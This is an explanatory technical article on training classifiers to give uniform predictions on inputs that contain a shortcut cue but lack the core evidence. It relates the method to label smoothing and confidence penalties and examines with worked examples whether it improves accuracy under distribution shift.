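# Training classifiers to be unsure about shortcut inputs, and whether it improves accuracy under distribution shift

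## What does it mean to train a classifier to be unsure?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier also gives each class a probability, and ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct class as high as possible. Uniform-target training does this too, but also trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all the classes when an input lacks the evidence for any answer. This is meant to make the network depend less on cues that merely accompany the right answer, and so make fewer mistakes when conditions change.

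The standard example of a shortcut involves cows and camels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagined a network that learns to tell the two apart from photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". Real systems behave somewhat like this thought experiment. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image-labelling service three photographs of cows. It labelled the one in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the other two, taken at the seaside, "cow" was not among the top five labels, though "mammal" appeared in one of the lists.

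Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal sets them off. Their network sorted images into 15 kinds of animal. It misclassified 19.06% of test images from locations in its training data and 41.04% of those from new locations. Cropping each image to a box around the animal cut the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery around the animal can't explain the whole gap.

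### Scores, probabilities and loss

The last layer of a classifier network produces one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cow on grass gets a logit of 3 for cow and 1 for camel. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities, and equal logits give each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$.

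Training needs a measure of how bad a set of probabilities is. The usual one is cross-entropy, which compares the prediction $p$ with a target distribution $q$:

$$H(q,p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\log p_k$$

For an ordinary labelled photograph, the target puts all its weight on the true class, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave that class. In the example, this is 0.13 if the animal is a cow and 2.13 if it is a camel, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that this loss, averaged over the data, is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

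Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is the cross-entropy of a distribution with itself, and it measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For the cow photograph it is 0.37, and the maximum for two classes is 0.69. Calling a classifier "unsure" means only that its predicted probabilities have high entropy.

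### Shortcuts

Ordinary cross-entropy has no term for which part of an image a classifier uses to predict the label. If grass predicts "cow" well enough, the classifier can rely on grass. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The animal's body is the core evidence, the part of the input that determines the label in every setting of interest.

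In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit those pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. The paper uses "shortcut" for a decision rule like this one, not for the cue it relies on. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule, so that information has to come from outside them. Uniform-target training is one way to supply it.

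What counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds. A lake in the background is a distraction for someone sorting them by anatomy, but someone sorting by habitat needs it. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds really do spend more time on water) from those that careless data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures; collecting more data the same way removes neither kind.

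Larger training sets have not made the problem go away either. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on billions of captioned web images pick up traces of JPEG compression and camera settings, because different subjects tend to come from different cameras and different processing. When they deliberately linked compression settings to classes, a weak link did little harm, but a strong one lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. A developer would never spot these traces by looking through the photographs, and uniform-target training requires the developer to identify a suspected shortcut first, which is unusually easy with grass.

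### Shortcut inputs and the objective

A shortcut input contains the suspected shortcut but not the core evidence. One example is the photograph of the cow with the cow painted out and the grass left in. The unaltered photograph with its true label is an intact input.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, made pictures like this from a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, either blacking out the box around the object or filling it with tiles of the surrounding background. Networks that they trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%. Networks that they trained on whole photographs of the same nine classes also got 42–46% of the tiled backgrounds right, with no object in view. Those are the predictions that uniform-target training sets out to flatten. (The tool matters: blacking out the exact outline of a cow leaves a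 cow-shaped hole, and the shape is core evidence.)

The same operation can be applied to video and text. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* (2019) uses a detector to find every person in a video and fills the boxes around them with an average colour, so a swimming clip still shows the pool but not the swimmer. *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) keeps the keywords in a document and randomly drops the words around them. It treats keywords as the shortcut because a word like "apple" can suggest the company even when the rest of the sentence is about breakfast.

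The training objective in words: ordinary cross-entropy on intact inputs, plus a weight $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy between the uniform target and the prediction on shortcut inputs. As a formula, with $x$ an intact input, $y$ its label, $\tilde{x}$ a shortcut input and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid\tilde{x})\Big]$$

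*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) used a loss of this form on images from unwanted classes, and showed that the second part of the loss is lowest when all the logits are equal and every class gets $1/K$. This is because the cross-entropy is the sum of $\log K$, which is fixed, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform target to the prediction, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

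Suppose the network relies entirely on the grass. It then gives cow a probability of 0.88 both for the intact photograph and for the shortcut input, where the cow is painted out. The loss is 0.13 on the intact photograph and 1.13 on the shortcut input (the average of 0.13 and 2.13), so with $\lambda=0.5$ the total is 0.69. The total would drop to 0.47 if the network kept its prediction on the intact photograph and returned an even split on the shortcut input. It can't do that using the grass alone, since both pictures contain the same grass.

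Published versions differ slightly. Moon and colleagues minimise the divergence, which is equivalent because it differs from the uniform-target loss only by the constant $\log K$. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* instead maximises the entropy of the prediction, which has the same optimum but different gradients. With two classes and a confidence of 0.99, the gradient on the top logit is 0.49 for the uniform-target loss and about 0.05 for the entropy version, so the entropy version has little effect when the network is most overconfident. Two older techniques, the confidence penalty and label smoothing, discourage confidence on every training input, whereas these methods do so only on shortcut inputs.

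The uniform target does not accurately describe the training data. If cows and camels are equally common, and 90% of the cows but 10% of the camels stand on grass, then a patch of grass makes "cow" 90% likely. Setting the target to 50% means choosing not to rely on that relationship outside the training data. The uniform target also doesn't account for how common each class is. If 80% of the animals are cows, the best estimate without any other evidence is an 80% chance of "cow".

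### Calibration

That brings in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. In the example that Guo and colleagues use, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should contain 80 correct ones. The common summary is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

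$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test photographs, and we sort its predictions into two bins, split at a confidence of 0.75. The lower bin holds 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.60, and 26 of them are correct, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap between accuracy and average confidence is 0.05. The upper bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 of them are correct, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its bin's share of the predictions, which gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11.

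If the average confidence in the upper bin were lowered to 0.80 and nothing else changed, the calibration error would fall to 0.02, but the classifier would still get the same 74 photographs right. A classifier that returned 50/50 for every picture in a balanced test set would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Accuracy and calibration can even move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues found that the test error of a network of the time fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its probabilities were getting worse. Better calibration after uniform-target training is therefore not evidence that the classifier has become more accurate.

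### Three measures of success

Papers in this area report several kinds of improvement that are easy to confuse. The most direct is accuracy under shift, which is the share of correct answers when the classes stay the same but the conditions change. The classifier must answer every time. In the running example, the test set would contain cows on beaches and camels on lawns.

Out-of-distribution detection is a different task. If the cow–camel classifier is shown an aeroplane, neither class is right, and the detector succeeds by flagging the picture as foreign, usually because the confidence is low. Detection is typically measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random foreign one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call generalising to shifted data and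 detecting it "fundamentally different goals". They argue that confidence measures doubt about which known class applies, and that an aeroplane can have features that happen to separate cats from dogs very well. They also trained a network with the same two-part loss as above, but with unrelated photographs in place of shortcut inputs. Detection improved on most of their tests with unfamiliar classes, while accuracy under shift dropped by more than 10%. This shows that a gain in detection can come with a loss in accuracy, but not that uniform-target training on shortcut inputs has the same effect, because unrelated photographs differ from pictures with the cow painted out.

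Moon and colleagues reported AUROC and ordinary accuracy separately. On Amazon product reviews, their uniform-target term alone raised AUROC from 80.6% to 82.6%. Ordinary accuracy rose from 84.7% to 85.0%, but that change is about as large as the variation between training runs.

A model should detect some shifts even when the classes are unchanged. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that a change in conditions can leave the task with no sensible answer, and that nobody has drawn a universal line between the shifts a model should handle and those it should flag. For example, if fog completely hides a cow, the correct label is still "cow", but a classifier shouldn't get credit for giving that label because the cow isn't visible in the image.

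The third measure is accuracy on the inputs left after the classifier abstains, or declines to answer, when its confidence is low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, formalise this as a classifier plus a separate selection rule that returns "don't know" below a threshold. They track both the share of inputs answered (coverage) and the error rate on that share. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 beach and lawn photographs right, and a threshold removes 30 photographs, 20 that it got wrong and 10 that it got right. Accuracy on the rest is 60 out of 70, or 86%, compared with 70% on the full set. The classifier itself is no more accurate, because abstaining corrected none of its wrong answers and discarded ten right ones. Abstaining may still be worthwhile in a hospital, where a doctor can take the rejected cases.

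Without a threshold for abstaining, a classifier returns the class with the largest probability even when its output is uniform, because softmax has no entry for "none of these". If all $K$ classes tie exactly, that choice is a guess, right one time in $K$ on a balanced test set. Exact ties are rare, and a near-tie can be worse than a guess. If a classifier gives 0.51 for cow and 0.49 for camel on every green picture, its output is almost uniform, but its choice still depends on the grass. Any threshold above 0.51 would make it abstain on those pictures, but without one it still answers "cow". Likewise, if the probability of camel for a cow on a beach falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the classifier still gets the picture wrong. To raise accuracy under shift, training has to change which logit is largest on intact photographs, and the added loss term doesn't include any.

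## How does the method follow from penalties on confidence?

Researchers trained classifiers towards the uniform target before anyone tried it on shortcut inputs. Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues published in 2016, mixes the uniform target into the label of every training example. It improved their Inception network's results on ImageNet, according to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), and many leading image classifiers have used it since. Uniform-target training applies the term that label smoothing adds to the loss to shortcut inputs instead of intact ones.

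### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes. For an input of class $y$, the target becomes

$$q_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[k=y]+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes and the common setting of $\varepsilon=0.1$, the label of a cow photograph is 95% cow and 5% camel. With an ordinary label, widening the gap between the two logits always lowers the loss. With the smoothed label, the loss starts to rise again once the gap passes 2.94, where the prediction is 95% cow.

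Putting this target into the cross-entropy formula splits the loss in two:

$$H(q,p)=(1-\varepsilon)\big[-\log p_y\big]+\varepsilon\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big]$$

This is the objective of uniform-target training, except that both parts use the same intact input. Dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives the weight $\lambda=\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

### The confidence penalty

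Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the labels alone and subtracted the entropy of the prediction from the loss, with a weight $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_y-\beta H(p)$$

The idea of penalizing confidence came from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus keeps a system exploring instead of settling early on one course of action. In ordinary classification, the penalty was meant to reduce overfitting, because a network that puts all its probability on one class for every training example has often fitted the training set too closely.

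They compared the penalty with label smoothing on six standard tasks. Lower scores are better on every metric except BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with human translations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word.

| Task | Measure | Neither | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
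| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Language modelling (Penn Treebank) | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation (WMT'14) | BLEU | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | Error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| Speech to text (Wall Street Journal) | Word error | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12.7% |

The gains in speech recognition are substantial, but the image results are weaker. The differences on MNIST are about as large as the reported uncertainty (0.06 points), and the confidence penalty gave no improvement on CIFAR-10 when training included randomly altered copies of the images. In translation, each method added just over one BLEU point to a network without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and almost nothing to a network with it. None of the six tasks tests accuracy under distribution shift.

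One variant of label smoothing accounts for how common each class is. Pereyra and colleagues tested it on the Wall Street Journal recordings by smoothing the labels towards the overall frequency of each output symbol. The word error rate was 11.0%, slightly lower than the 11.3% with the uniform target.

### Two directions of the same divergence

Both methods pull predictions towards the uniform distribution, which I will write as $u$ in the formulas, but they measure the distance differently.

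 Label smoothing adds $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. The confidence penalty adds $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$, the divergence from the prediction to the uniform distribution. Leaving out constants and weights, that follows from writing them out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)=-\log K-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p_k \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)=\log K-H(p)$$

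Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this reversal. (Their formula for label smoothing has a minus sign in front of the divergence, which would favour confident predictions. Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, give it with a plus.)

The direction matters because training follows the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. Raising logit $z_k$ slightly changes $\log p_k$ at a rate of $1-p_k$ and the log-probability of every other class at a rate of $-p_k$. Applying this to the two divergences gives

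$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\frac{1}{K} \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)}{\partial z_k}=p_k\big(\log p_k+H(p)\big)$$

With three classes, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11. The gradient on the top logit is 0.98 − 0.33 = 0.65 for label smoothing and 0.98 × (−0.02 + 0.11) = 0.09 for the confidence penalty. The table adds a less confident prediction and a more confident one, with both penalties at a weight of 1.

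| Prediction | $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,u)$ | Gradient on top logit, label smoothing | Gradient on top logit, confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| (0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001) | 5.04 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

The two penalties are almost interchangeable at 60% confidence, but at 99.98% the entropy term has almost no effect, even though this is the prediction that most needs correction. This happens because softmax flattens out at the extremes. If the top logit leads the other two by 10, cutting the lead to 9 only moves the top probability from 0.9999 to 0.9998, so the entropy barely changes. But the log-probabilities of the other two classes each rise by almost 1, and $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$ depends on those.

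The same weight can therefore put the lowest loss at very different levels of confidence under label smoothing and the confidence penalty. Pereyra and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results with a weight of 0.1 for both methods. With ten classes, that weight puts the lowest loss at a confidence of 91% for label smoothing and about 99.96% for the confidence penalty.

For shortcut inputs, the choice between an entropy term and a uniform-target loss should matter most when the network already relies on the shortcut. A network trained from scratch usually starts with nearly uniform predictions, and an entropy term can keep its confidence from building up. If a network already predicts "cow" with 99.98% confidence whenever an image contains grass, the entropy term's gradient is very small, while the uniform-target loss still has a large one.

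### The family between them

Meister and colleagues treated the two penalties as the ends of a single family. For a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and using entropy as the measure of spread, they define

$$J_\alpha(u\,\|\,p)=\frac{H\big((1-\alpha)u+\alpha p\big)-(1-\alpha)H(u)-\alpha H(p)}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

The numerator is the entropy of a mixture of the uniform distribution and the prediction, minus the average of their separate entropies, weighted in the same proportions. This difference is zero only if the prediction is uniform. The formula becomes the confidence penalty as $\alpha$ approaches 0 and label smoothing as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it gives 1.10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, compared with 0.99 for the confidence penalty and 1.98 for label smoothing.

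They trained translation models across this range and found that label smoothing had no special advantage. On one German–English dataset, the BLEU score was 35.7 without any penalty, 36.9 with label smoothing at the usual strength of 0.1, and 37.2 when that strength was tuned. A tuned confidence penalty and the best setting between it and label smoothing both reached 37.5. On a French–English dataset, tuned label smoothing scored 37.5 and the tuned confidence penalty 37.4, compared with 35.2 without either.

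Translation quality depended more on how spread out the trained model's predictions were than on which penalty was used. The average entropy of the predictions shared about five times as much information with the BLEU score as $\alpha$ did. More entropy improved translations up to a point, then made them worse. Label smoothing was also harder to tune, because a narrower range of strengths came within about 1% of the best score.

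Meister and colleagues recommend the confidence penalty over label smoothing for generating language because a language model should be able to assign zero probability to words that can't come next. Label smoothing prevents this, since its penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p)$, becomes infinite if any class has zero probability. I don't think their advice applies to shortcut inputs, where the aim is to keep every class possible.

 

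### Why a penalty on every input misses the shortcut

Both penalties depend only on the output probabilities. Suppose one network recognises cows by the grass and another by the animal, and both give "cow" a probability of 0.88 for a cow on grass. Label smoothing at 0.1 gives both a loss of 0.23 on that photograph. The confidence penalty is also the same for both, because their predictions have the same entropy. The networks would differ only on a picture with the cow painted out, and neither penalty uses such pictures.

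That comparison covers a single photograph. Over a whole training set, a confidence penalty on every input could still favour one network over the other, because a network that relies on grass will be confident about some cows and wrong about others. Whether this helps is partly an empirical question.

### Tests on data with shortcuts

Some recent evidence suggests that label smoothing makes networks ignore irrelevant material. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, pasted handwritten digits over parts of CIFAR-10 photographs and trained networks to classify the photographs. Kudo then used a second model to identify the digit from the first network's internal activations. The second model did much worse when the first network had been trained with label smoothing, so those activations contained less information about the digit. Accuracy on the photographs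 did not improve significantly. The digits were also random, so they could not serve as a shortcut.

Kudo's other experiment comes closer. Each image contained one whole digit and 12 cropped fragments of the same digit, so the fragments predicted the label but added nothing to what the whole digit showed. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the prediction covered the fragments after ordinary training, but only the whole digit after label smoothing. Accuracy was 97.99% with ordinary training and 98.05% with label smoothing. Kudo did not test accuracy under shift, which would have required putting fragments of a different digit around the whole one, and leaves such applications to future work.

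*MaxSup* (2025) gives a reason to expect less from label smoothing. It finds that the technique dampens overconfidence only when the prediction is correct, and induces overconfidence on misclassified examples. Rearranging the label-smoothing loss shows where this comes from, with $\bar{z}$ as the average logit:

$$H(q,p)=-\log p_y+\varepsilon\,(z_y-\bar{z})$$

The extra term always pushes down the logit of the true class. This limits the network's confidence when it is already right, but opposes the correction when it is wrong. For example, a cow on a beach that the network labels "camel" could teach it to use the animal instead of the scenery, and the extra term weakens that correction. The effect on a single example is modest. In the three-class example, if the true class is one of those with probability 0.01, label smoothing reduces the upward push on its logit from 0.99 to 0.92.

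Label smoothing did badly in a direct test of accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, reduced CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to two classes each and replaced the first value in every training image with a small number whose sign indicated the class. They left the test images unchanged and trained logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, at 20 smoothing strengths from 0 to 0.75. Test error was high at every strength. Training without any penalty failed too, so label smoothing didn't cause the problem, but it didn't fix it either. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, gave much lower error at every strength above zero.

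Their explanation is that label smoothing favours features that vary little within a class. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest only when every cow picture gets exactly the same prediction. A cue that is identical in every cow picture makes this easy, whereas the cows themselves vary in pose and colour. Chidambaram and Ge proved that, in linear models with two classes, the weight on the more variable feature shrinks to zero as the variation in the steadier one does. They saw the same failure on handwritten digits with backgrounds that matched the class. All of these experiments were small, and a planted pixel value that always indicates the correct class is an unusually clean shortcut.

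A related penalty has done much better on more realistic data. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts with an artificial task in which each example had 300 numbers. One was core evidence that always matched the label. Another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing, and the rest were noise. A linear classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. The shortcut was ten times larger than the core evidence, so a small weight on it was enough to classify most of the training set correctly, and the classifier used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

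Such a classifier has a large margin (the logit in favour of the correct label) on examples where the shortcut works and a smaller one where it fails. Puli and colleagues proved that, in this task, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the core evidence, provided there are more training examples than input dimensions. They therefore tried four losses that discourage large margins on all training examples. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared logit, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed earlier for different reasons.

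They tested these losses on three datasets. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for the type of bird; in CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair colour; and in CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land. With the squared-logit penalty, it rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA and from 60.1% to 69.9% on CivilComments.

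Those figures are averages of only two runs, and Puli and colleagues chose the settings using validation data that included shortcut labels. When they chose the settings using only class labels, the penalty still beat ordinary training on all three datasets, by between 7 and 13 points. But ordinary training is an unreliable baseline here, because changing its learning rate and weight decay on CelebA changed worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

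These results can't simply be credited to the confidence penalty, because the squared penalty acts differently on confident predictions. With two classes and a logit difference of $f$, the squared penalty has a gradient of $2f$ and the entropy term has a gradient of $p(1-p)f$, where $p$ is the confidence. At high confidence, the first gradient keeps growing with $f$ while the second approaches zero. At $f=10$, they are 20 and about 0.0005.

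The two sets of experiments also differ in their shortcuts. Chidambaram and Ge's planted value was right for every training image, so a classifier could give a whole class the same output by using that value alone. Puli and colleagues' shortcut had exceptions, so relying on it made the margins uneven. Pressure towards even outputs would thus favour the planted value in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, but the core evidence in Puli and colleagues'. The effect of weight decay depends instead on the size of the cue. Weight decay counteracted the planted value, which was so small that the classifier needed a large weight to use it. It did not stop the classifier from relying on the shortcut in the artificial task, where the shortcut was large and needed only a small weight.

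### From every input to chosen inputs

Pereyra and colleagues had already tried a penalty that applies only when the entropy of a prediction falls below a threshold. That penalty selects inputs by how confident the network is, whereas the targeted methods select them by what they contain.

Several of these appeared in 2018. Equalizer, an image-captioning model, was trained to give words for men and women equal probability when the person in the picture was masked. Feng and colleagues raised the entropy of language models' predictions on sentences cut down to a few words. Dhamija and colleagues used the uniform target on images from unwanted classes, and at the end of that year outlier exposure extended the idea to large collections of unrelated data. In 2019, *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?* applied an entropy term to videos with the people masked out, and in 2020 Moon and colleagues applied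 the uniform target to keywords. Bias-weighted soft targets, also from 2020, used intact inputs again but smoothed each label according to how confidently a biased model (one that sees or learns only the suspected shortcut) could predict it.

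## Why would doubt about a damaged input change the answer on an intact one?

A toy problem shows when doubt learned on shortcut inputs carries over to intact ones. Suppose a set of blurry photographs has equal numbers of cows and camels. The background (the shortcut) matches the animal in 90% of the photographs, with grass for cows and sand for camels. The blurred outline (the core evidence) looks like the right animal in 80%. Within each species, whether the background matches is independent of whether the outline does.

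The best classifier for these photographs weighs each cue by its log-odds, the logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. This is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the background and log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the outline. Because the cues are independent given the label, their log-odds add up:

$$f=2.20\,s+1.39\,c$$

Here $f$ is the logit for cow minus the logit for camel, $s$ is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and $c$ is +1 for a cow-like outline and −1 for a camel-like one. For a cow-like outline on sand, $f$ is −0.81, so the classifier gives "camel" a probability of 0.69. It follows the background whenever the background and outline conflict. Now suppose we use the classifier in a place where the background matches the animal only 10% of the time.

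| Background | Outline | Per 100 training photographs | Per 100 after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 72 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 18 |

A classifier that relies on the background gets 90 photographs right before the shift and 10 after it, while one that relies on the outline gets 80 right both before and after.

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced Colored MNIST, an image version of this problem. The task is to sort red and green handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. According to *Fishr* (2021), random label flips limit a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy, while colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and finds that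 the ordinary classifier is wrong 90% of the time once the link between colour and label reverses.

### The additive case

Consider a classifier that can only add up its cues:

$$f=b+w_s s+w_c c$$

Painting out the animal sets $c$ to zero. The uniform target then requires $f=0$ on grass and on sand, so $b+w_s=0$ and $b-w_s=0$, which gives $b=w_s=0$. This changes the answer on intact photographs because the classifier uses the same background weight on both kinds of input. With that weight at zero, the classifier uses only the outline, and its accuracy is 80% in both places.

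The paint doesn't change this. If it adds a constant $m$ to the logit difference, the two conditions become $b+m+w_s=0$ and $b+m-w_s=0$, which still force $w_s$ to zero. But this holds only if the shortcut inputs include both backgrounds. If they all showed grass, the classifier could set $m$ to cancel the grass's effect and keep its background weight for intact photographs.

In actual training, the uniform target competes with the ordinary loss, so the background weight never reaches zero. The classifier still follows the outline when the two cues conflict, provided the outline has the larger weight, which it does when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.39. At $\lambda=1$, the background weight is 0.67 and the outline weight is 1.17.

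In this example, uniform-target training lowers in-distribution accuracy by 10 points and raises accuracy under shift by 70 points. It improves accuracy whenever the background's match rate falls below 80%. Xiao and colleagues found a similar trade-off with real photographs, using a different method. They trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The network was 17.3 points more accurate on test images of that kind than one trained on ordinary photographs, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. They also estimated that standard networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the images correctly.

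The toy problem has this trade-off because its core evidence is weak. If the outline were right 95% of the time, its log-odds would be 2.94, and the best classifier would follow it in conflicts without any extra loss. A real network might still rely on the background. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a network uses the shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently, the loss on them flattens out, leaving little gradient for learning the core evidence. Uniform-target training could then improve accuracy under shift without making in-distribution performance worse. Clear photographs of cows are probably closer to this case than to the blurry ones.

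### The escape

A neural network isn't limited to adding up cues. It can also learn to recognise the damage and respond to the background only when there is none. Let $d$ be 1 if the photograph contains a painted-out patch and 0 if it doesn't:

$$f=(1-d)\,(2.20\,s+1.39\,c)$$

This gives an even split on shortcut inputs. On intact photographs, it is exactly the classifier from ordinary training, so accuracy after the shift is still 10%. The table compares the options at $\lambda=1$ (totals use unrounded losses).

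| Classifier | Loss on intact inputs | Loss on shortcut inputs | Total | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, additive | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 90% | 10% |
| Outline only | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 80% | 80% |
| Best additive classifier | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 80% | 80% |
| Damage detector | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 90% | 10% |

The damage detector minimises both losses separately, so it has the lowest total loss for any $\lambda$. The objective therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut. If uniform-target training works on a flexible network, the reason is that training happens to reach a different solution, perhaps because the damage is hard to detect or the network shares most of its features between damaged and intact inputs.

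More realistic editing doesn't fully prevent this. Suppose an image editor replaced the cow with perfectly convincing grass. The network could no longer detect the paint, but it could still detect whether the image contains an animal. It could then give cow and camel equal probability when there is no animal, and classify by the background when there is one. This would require learning what animals look like in general, which is harder than detecting a grey rectangle, but not how cows differ from camels.

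### Do networks notice the damage?

Networks respond strongly to masks even without being trained to. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) tested ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs with patches blacked out. Its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was missing, they had little to do with the original subject. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of separate patches, mostly avoided the problem when the researchers left patches out instead of blacking them out. Leaving patches out removes the black squares, but a network could still learn to detect that the subject is missing.

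In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) replaced pixels in CIFAR-10 images and trained a network with just three convolutional layers to find the replacements. The network made almost no errors when every replaced pixel had the same fixed value, but did much worse when the new values were averages of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. A plain grey or black mask is therefore about the easiest kind of damage to detect.

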